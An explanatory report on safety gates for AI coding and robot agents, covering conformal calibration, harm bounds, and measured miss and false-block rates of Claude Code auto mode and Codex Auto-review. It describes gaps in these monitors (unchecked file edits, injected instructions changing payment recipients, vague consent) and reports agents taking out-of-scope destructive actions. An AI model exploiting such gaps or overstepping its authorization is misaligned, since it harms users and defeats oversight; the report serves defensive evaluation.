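The adapted rule did not reduce the demand on the user's attention, whereas a simple limit on the number of questions cut it by more than half and kept about 90% of the reward. The review checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. The questions were mostly about preferences. A limit can be dangerous if it also applies to safety checks, because once the agent has used up its questions, it carries on without asking. The researchers exempted confirmations that the service's rules required, and a gate would need a similar exemption.

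An agent can also search for the answer before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) derives how many searches should fail before the agent asks. In its example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. This approach makes sense only if the searches are safe.

All these rules depend on the person's answer being reliable. But people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them, so an extra question can make their other answers less reliable.

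### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

The formulas above need calibrated probabilities, and agents' own estimates are often far from calibrated. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works with uncalibrated scores. It uses past cases to find how low the score of a correct answer tends to be, and then keeps every answer that scores at least that high. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, the planner that asks which bowl to put in the microwave. It works as follows:

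1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability.
2. Before the robot goes into use, the researchers collect N example cases and mark the right option in each. A case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model rated the right option poorly.
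3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. The researchers sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is called q̂.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

Suppose there are 19 example cases and the acceptable error rate is 15%. The threshold is then the 17th score, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. For the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", the model might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35. Both remain, so the robot asks. If the user says "the plastic bowl" and the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.04, only one option remains and the robot goes ahead.

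The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among them. The chance that it is one of the 17 lowest is 17/20, or 85%. In that case, the robot keeps the right option, and the person can pick it if the robot asks.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the agent ask for help more often. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of kitchen tasks with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E. The plans succeeded at the same rate with both models.

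The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set can give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter cutoff, chosen so that 99% of such sets would meet the target. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task and small error rates for single steps don't add up to a large one.

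The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler method, which adds options until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned the simpler method to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
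| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for planning with fewer questions than the simpler method. It still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made many of the requests ambiguous, so a robot in normal use might need less help. *Introspective Planning* (2024), a later method, asked fewer unnecessary questions about clear requests and kept fewer unsafe options.

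In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks despite the 85% target, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same assumption and suggests relaxing it by multiplying the language model's score by a SayCan-style feasibility score before calibration.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot samples several movements from its controller, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model choose from descriptions of the outcomes and a "none of the above" option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot executes it. If several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements, and it learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this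 system did 30% better than earlier methods without calibration.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal guarantee covers the error rate over many cases and doesn't ensure that any particular action is right. KnowNo can still discard the right option, keep a single wrong one and carry it out without asking for help. Its guarantee also counts all errors equally, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting an apple in the wrong bin.

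Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the rate of harm instead. In *CORA*, the phone agent with a separate risk scorer, the user chooses a harm budget α. The software then finds the highest threshold for which

(harmful steps executed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

on n labeled example steps. This budget works like a spending allowance. With α at 5%, the software chose a threshold of 0.952, and 2.42% of the proposed steps were both harmful and executed. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have let through only 0.56%, while the share of steps executed would have fallen from 90% to 86%. The calibrated gate kept its promise, but a cautious user might have preferred the arbitrary threshold.

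The budget is also a percentage of all proposed steps, including those the gate stops. If an agent proposes 100 steps, executes ten and does harm with one, it has stayed within a 1% budget even though 10% of its executed steps were harmful. On 150 phone tasks designed to invite harm, *CORA* executed harmful actions in 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for the underlying agent without the gate.

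*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted outputs instead, which is closer to what most users would expect. But this takes a lot of data. With the paper's standard bound, 500 accepted outputs with no errors show only that the error rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

An average can also hide failures in a small but dangerous group of actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which a planted instruction changes part of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. Recipients and similar targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data. If all the violations fall in those fields, a 1% limit across all fields allows a violation rate of 1%/0.12, or about 8%, among them. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet the gate let through every attacked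 target field.

Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of field. This cut the attack success rate from 39.7% to zero in recorded runs, but task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate rejected every suspicious call. Rare types are also hard to certify. The lowest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. The researchers had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials in any one calibration set, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

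Finally, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the examples. If conditions change, the error rate can exceed the limit by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they give any event. With a 2% limit and a distance of 0.10, the error rate could be up to 12%. In one test by Rahman and colleagues, attackers stopped using text that the detector could match word for word. With the threshold still set for the earlier attacks, the gate let through violations in 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the average to 0.04%, but the gate then changed or blocked 84% of the harmless fields. Recalibration also needs labeled examples of the new conditions, which are unlikely to exist when a new attack begins.

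### A cautious upper bound on harm

A scorer usually reports a single probability of harm, averaged over everything that might be true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the threshold with the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts. A theory here is a complete account of how the world produces the data, including how likely each action is to cause harm.

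Suppose an agent wants to delete a table from a database, and the evidence leaves three theories. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| A current backup exists | 70% | 1% |
| The backup is a day old | 25% | 2% |
| There is no backup | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 4.2%, so a gate with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. A cautious gate that counted the third theory as plausible would block the deletion, because that theory predicts a 60% chance of harm.

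Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. This α is unrelated to *CORA*'s harm budget. With α at 0.04, the third theory qualifies because its 5% probability is more than 4% of that combined total. With α at 0.10, it does not qualify, and the highest remaining prediction is 2%, which is lower than the average. The method is therefore cautious only if α is small enough.

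The researchers prove how small it must be. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound at any step. The prior probability is the one that a theory had before any evidence. The data need not come from a fixed source, so this guarantee can survive changes that would break a conformal one. However, the true theory must be among those considered, with a prior above zero. If nobody thought of the possibility that the backup is missing, the bound cannot protect against it.

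They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent earns more by choosing better arms, but the machine explodes if a single reward is too high. There are 1,024 equally likely possibilities for how the rewards work, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. With very small values of α, the gate rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With values close to 1, the gate rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the method did about as well as a gate that used the average, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions.

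Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% risk, because the risks add up over as many as 25 actions. To keep the total risk over 25 actions below 1%, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.04%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how many actions the agent will take, as well as how much harm each mistake could do.

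The cautious bound still requires someone to choose a threshold, and also a value for α. It protects against a scorer that gives too much weight to a wrong theory, but it causes more false blocks. Bengio and colleagues don't know how to limit these false blocks, since simple theories that fit all the evidence may still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to rule out some of these theories. There is also no practical way yet to calculate the probabilities of all the relevant theories outside a toy problem. A neural network could approximate them, but the agent proposing the actions might then learn to exploit the network's errors.

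## How often do the permission checkers of coding agents let dangerous actions through?

Anthropic reports that its permission checker missed 17% of the actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and OpenAI reports about 10% for its own. Independent researchers tested the same products on deliberately vague requests and found miss rates between 54% and 93%. The rates differ largely because the tests count different actions as dangerous.

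### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to a setting that turns off permission prompts altogether. In August, Anthropic made it the default on several plans, and by late November it was the default on all of them. The classifier that judged the branch deletion in the first section comes at the end of a longer sequence:

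1. The program runs actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and actions that the user has approved in advance. It suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to cover almost any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command.
2. It allows most edits to files inside the project folder without a check, because the programmer can review them later in the version history.
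3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. Its quick first answer works as a filter, with instructions to block when in doubt, and only what the filter blocks goes on to the slower reasoning stage.

The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and pushing code straight to the main branch. The classifier must also check whether the user authorized the action, since an action can serve the user's goal without being authorized. Companies can add their own rules and name the servers they trust.

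After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the refusal. When repeated blocks require the user to step in, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the pending action, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review a month later. It checks Codex actions that would leave the sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands without network access. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the requests that go to the reviewer include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the designated folder and visits to new websites.

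The reviewer is a second Codex agent. If it refuses an action, the main agent gets the reason and an instruction to take a substantially safer path or stop and ask the user. The program interrupts the main agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users overrule that type of refusal.

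Both designs let the agent edit ordinary project files without a check.

### The companies' own error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but exceeded its authority. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

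| | False-block rate, real calls | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, synthetic data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter plus reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the filter has blocked, so it can correct false blocks but can't catch dangerous actions that the filter missed. It also adds a miss whenever it wrongly overturns a block. In this test, it removed about 95% of the false blocks but made the miss rate on overeager actions about 2.5 times as high.

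Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current documentation is stricter and requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for real overeager actions under this standard.

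The 17% is also imprecise, since nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer in Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and missed 9.7%. These cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI published no sample size for either figure.

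The two companies' miss rates are not a fair way to rank their products, because synthetic cases may be more blatant than real ones. Auto mode itself missed only 5.7% of its synthetic set. OpenAI measured the 99.1% on requests that users had approved, so the remaining 0.9% is the false-block rate only if those users were right to approve them.

Since March, Anthropic has moved auto mode's classifier to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the classifier now receives a summary of what would be lost before a command that could discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested an update by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more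 malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Compared with people

In March, Anthropic wrote that a 17% miss rate was a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully reviewed every action. Its August study was about how carefully people review actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). The following table is based on the published counts.

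| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. At their overall refusal rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They caught six, so these commands were apparently harder for people to recognize as dangerous too.

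Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate did not change.

This is good evidence that people who approve prompts by habit miss most dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers whose own database is at stake, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not apply to commands that are dangerous only because of who owns a file. The comparison also reports no false blocks.

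Anthropic's usage data suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they don't read them or that most commands are harmless. Anthropic notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do look critically at some requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and for those users the alternative to auto mode is no review at all.

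Anthropic also compared harm in real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

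Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm overall. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions, six with serious harm, and 300 auto-mode sessions, seven with serious harm. The rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% for manual mode and 2.3% for auto mode, even though auto mode had more sessions with serious harm. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The tester study is stronger evidence because it compares people and auto mode on identical commands.

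### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 requests. The requests are of four kinds: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. They vary in how directly they are worded, how many objects they could cover and whether they concern a low-impact or high-impact system.

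Each request has a fixed list of objects that the agent may change. If the user writes "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. The researchers placed such similar objects together to test whether the gate could distinguish changes the user had authorized from those the user had not.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests once in isolated copies of the environment and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another Claude model compared each action with the list. A human checker agreed with that model's labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions, and reversing the other six would hardly change the results.

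| Actions | Out of scope | Missed | Miss rate | Acceptable | Blocked by mistake | False-block rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| File edits, unchecked | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

More than a third of the actions (93 of 253) never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. The benchmark keeps its lists of jobs, services and stored files in such files. When the agent could not find the usual command for canceling a job, which would have gone to the classifier, it sometimes opened the list and deleted the entry instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the gate. Codex would presumably have the same gap, since its sandbox also permits edits in the project folder.

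This gap matters more in some projects than in others. Deleting a line from a local list of jobs often has no effect on the jobs themselves. But some teams describe their servers or data pipelines in project files and let software apply any change automatically. In those projects, an edit can do as much damage as a command.

Requests to delete stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses, 49 of them through unchecked edits. Without these requests, the miss rate would have been 64%, still far above Anthropic's figure.

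The classifier blocked more actions on high-impact systems, whether or not the user had authorized them. Between low-impact and high-impact systems, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%. This looks more like a stricter threshold than an improvement in distinguishing authorized actions from unauthorized ones. The classifier also seemed more likely to block commands with many targets than a single deletion aimed at the wrong person's branch, although this pattern was weaker within each kind of task.

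To measure the gate's effect on whole tasks, Ji and colleagues ran the same agent with permission checks turned off. It completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks. In auto mode, safe service restarts rose from 14 to 19 out of 32, safe file deletions fell by one, and the counts for the other two kinds of task did not change.

### Newer versions on the same benchmark

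In November, Yang and colleagues ran the 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a checker, so their results are comparable to the 70.3% in the table above, not the 81.0%.

| Agent | Miss rate | False-block rate | Tasks that ended with out-of-scope changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) | 13 of 128 |
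| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) | 54 of 128 |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) | 24 of 128 |

On these requests, the checkers were little better than chance at telling out-of-scope actions from acceptable ones. Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the acceptable ones. Claude Code blocked 46% and 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Claude Code's lower miss rate may not mean that its classifier has improved since April. The agent model and the labeling method had also changed, and the sample is small. The checker's verdicts on the same actions also vary. When Yang and colleagues sent it the same 24 out-of-scope actions two more times, it missed 10 and then 16.

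The last column of the table depends on both the agent proposing actions and the checker reviewing them. Codex's agent submitted 84 out-of-scope actions and Claude Code's submitted 24, so even with equally good checkers, more of Codex's tasks would have ended badly. Users therefore can't use the miss rate alone to estimate how much damage to expect.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Chance does not explain the difference between Anthropic's 17% and the 81% reported by Ji and colleagues, because the plausible range for the 17% extends only to about 30%. Unchecked edits explain part of the difference, since leaving them out lowers the 81% to 70%. The rest comes mainly from the choice of cases.

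Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or that someone had noticed later. If an agent deleted the wrong one of two similar files and nobody noticed, that deletion could not be in the set. The set therefore probably leans toward recognizably dangerous actions, such as a force-push, and the miss rate for all overeager actions in normal use could be higher than 17%.

In AmPermBench, by contrast, nearly every out-of-scope action looks like the task the user requested, and only the owner, component or environment is wrong. In the November test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that did not appear in the request or in the results of earlier commands, as in the first section's example of a colleague's experiment files.

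A simple example shows how one gate can produce both numbers. Suppose it misses 10% of blatant oversteps and 80% of subtle ones. In a test with nine blatant cases for every subtle one, its miss rate is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%.

In a test with only subtle cases, it is 80%.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's figures. Auto-review refused 90% of OpenAI's synthetic cases and 7% of the out-of-scope actions in AmPermBench, though the two tests used different reviewer models. What a company should expect from either product depends on which kind of mistake its agents make. The blatant cases probably matter more for developers who mostly work alone in their own repositories. Ambiguous cases are likely to be common in teams that share clusters, storage and branches, and for them 17% would be too low an estimate of the miss rate.

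### What the rates mean for 100,000 actions

Estimating the number of errors from the error rates requires knowing how common dangerous actions are. Neither company has published that figure, so the following calculation assumes that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and uses Anthropic's error rates for the full classifier.

Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are acceptable. The gate blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 400 (0.4%) of the acceptable ones, so only about one in six of its blocks (83 of 483) is correct.

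| Share of actions that are dangerous | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The number of false blocks hardly changes from row to row, because almost all actions in every row are acceptable. So as an agent becomes safer, a larger share of the blocks are mistakes.

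A count of refusals is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a gate prevents. Anthropic cites refusals in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But a gate that wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions would produce at least one refusal in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 acceptable actions and no dangerous ones. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. If it wrongly refuses 0.9% of acceptable requests, false blocks alone would account for six or seven of those refusals.

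False blocks are less of a nuisance than these proportions suggest because the agent usually finds another way without involving the user, as it did after four of the seven refusals in OpenAI's snapshot. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would hit a false block about once every 250 actions. If they were spread evenly, it would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks per session after about 5,000 actions.

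If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the fast filter alone would miss about 7 dangerous actions per 100,000 actions and block about 8,500 acceptable ones. Adding the reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 of those false blocks but causes about 10 more misses. By the previous section's rule for weighing misses against false blocks, the reasoning stage is worth adding if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. That is probably true when the worst outcome is an afternoon spent restoring files. A team whose agents can reach a live payment system might prefer the filter alone, but it would block about 1 in 12 of their actions.

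The number of misses also grows with use. Under the same assumptions, if a company had 1,000 programmers, each with an agent that takes 100 actions a day, about 17 dangerous actions would get through among the 100,000 taken daily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

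## What does a scorer need to see to judge an action?

To judge an action, a scorer needs to know which objects the user allowed the agent to change, which objects the action would affect, and how. Many of the misses in the previous section came from checkers that lacked one of these facts, and a more capable model that lacked the same fact usually did no better. The agent's own explanation is a less reliable source, because it can contain the same mistake that led to the action.

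Even a highly capable scorer cannot tell an acceptable action from a dangerous one if the two look identical in its input. If it blocks that input with probability b, it wrongly blocks the acceptable action with probability b and misses the dangerous one with probability 1 − b. These error rates always add up to 100%, so changing the threshold lowers one only by raising the other. The total can fall only if the scorer receives information that distinguishes the two actions.

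### What the user authorized

A vague request leads an agent to propose more bad actions, and a gate has only the same vague request to judge them by. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations task, each in 32 wordings, with no permission checks. Among the runs in which an agent acted, it changed a wrong object 9.6% of the time when the request named the target exactly and 75.1% of the time with the vaguest wording. The agents acted about as often when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more damage (64.0%, compared with 65.5%).

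Yang and colleagues investigated why the permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code had missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions. They sent the recorded actions to the checkers again, without executing them, and changed one condition at a time.

They first replaced each checker's model with a stronger one from the same company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all 197 requests that reached the slower reasoning stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier gives no verdict, so false blocks also rose, from 23 to 134 out of 224 acceptable actions from another set of tasks.

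The researchers then tested the effect of additional information, using nine models and a shared checking procedure. The table shows the miss rates on all 143 out-of-scope actions, averaged over the models.

| | Request and commands only | Results of earlier commands added | Owner, status and other details of each target also added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original request | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| Request with its scope stated | 9% | 2% | 1% |

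With the original requests, the extra information reduced false blocks from 25% to 16% but did not reduce misses. For 132 of the 143 actions, the missing rules appeared in neither the request nor the results, so the extra information could not supply them. Knowing that a colleague owns an experiment file, for example, doesn't show whether the user wanted it deleted. Codex's reviewer already reads the results of earlier commands and can run its own queries, yet it had the highest miss rate of the three products.

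The statements of scope in the second row supply the missing rule. For one cleanup task, the statement limits deletion to files in the development environment that belong to the user "alex" and to the software component "auth". It doesn't list the files, so the checker still has to work out which ones qualify. The statements also helped the products' own checkers:

| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
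|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. The rates for the original requests differ from the earlier 54%, 93% and 80% because the checkers judged the same actions again. Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold could not have achieved.

These results come from ideal conditions. Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements contain the same rules that define which actions count as out of scope. The experiment shows how well checkers apply complete and correct rules, but not how well they would do with the rules a busy user remembers to write down.

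Incomplete clarification can increase the number of harmful actions. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 96 requests from the same benchmark and explained an unfamiliar name for the environment, but not whose jobs or files the user meant. Many agents that had previously stopped to ask about the name now went ahead, and 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong target. With a separate model reviewing each command, the number of tasks with unauthorized changes still rose from 10 to 25 out of 96 after this clarification.

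Complete statements at the start of a task worked much better. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, the agents proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks incomplete after its checker denied attempts to write to a memory file. The statements therefore helped more by preventing bad proposals than by helping the gate catch them.

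Qu and colleagues found a similar effect in their tests of coding agents. When they removed an explicit statement of what the user had consented to, the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0% to 17.1%. But they warn that an agent given such a statement may just be matching its actions to the text. Good behavior when the limits are spelled out is therefore weak evidence that the agent can infer them when they are not.

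Standing policies benefit from the same detail. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on synthetic actions, using rules such as one against permanently deleting data. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, one of the models, Jev 1.14, missed 10.7% of the hazards and flagged 30.6% of the harmless actions. With examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, it missed 1.8% and flagged 4.8%. All 23 models missed fewer hazards with the examples, and 21 also flagged fewer harmless actions. Beno develops a commercial approval product. The examples also drew on the same rulebook as the labels, so this test shares the main limitation of the one by Yang and colleagues.

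Claude Code users can write down lasting limits in two places. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier reads the project's instruction file, which the agent also reads. It also reads a list of trusted repositories, storage and internal services in the user's or company's settings. It ignores such a list in the project's own settings files, because otherwise a downloaded project could grant itself permissions.

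A scorer can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for 15 of those 16 approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. A product that treats authorization as a requirement would have to block actions with low authorization ratings, whatever their risk rating.

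### What the action would do

The programming tool "make" runs commands listed in a file named Makefile in the current folder. By convention, "make clean" deletes files that the computer can easily regenerate, but it will run whatever the Makefile lists under "clean". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe two folders in which an agent proposes the same command, "make clean && make". In one, the command deletes only the build folder, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. A scorer that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart.

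Claude Code's classifier has instructions to consider what a command would do, not only its text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents, which are part of the agent's recorded actions. But the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has only read, such as a Makefile that came with the project.

Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

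1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's files and programs.
2. It runs the command there with network access turned off, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report. This covers lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
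4. A separate language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked an agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. The command also deleted three tables, but Claude Code's classifier allowed it. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data would be lost without a backup. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update script.

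The researchers compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request in the obvious way causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks that ask the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext |
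|---|---:|---:|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Six other systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark themselves and corrected what they considered false alarms in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper still had the lowest rate, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the others. In the most direct comparison, they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and used the same OpenAI model for both. On SABER, the share of tasks with harmful outcomes was 14.8% with the built-in classifier and 10.0% with Caper. On YoloFS-Ext, it was 62.7% with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper. The larger drop on YoloFS-Ext is unsurprising, since the harm in its tasks can't be seen from the command alone.

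A scorer that reads only the text can't distinguish a dangerous task from its safe twin when the two look identical, so on average it must block both at the same rate. Claude Code's classifier blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of the harmless ones. TS-Guard, the guard model trained on labeled tool calls, blocked 8.8% of each. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins.

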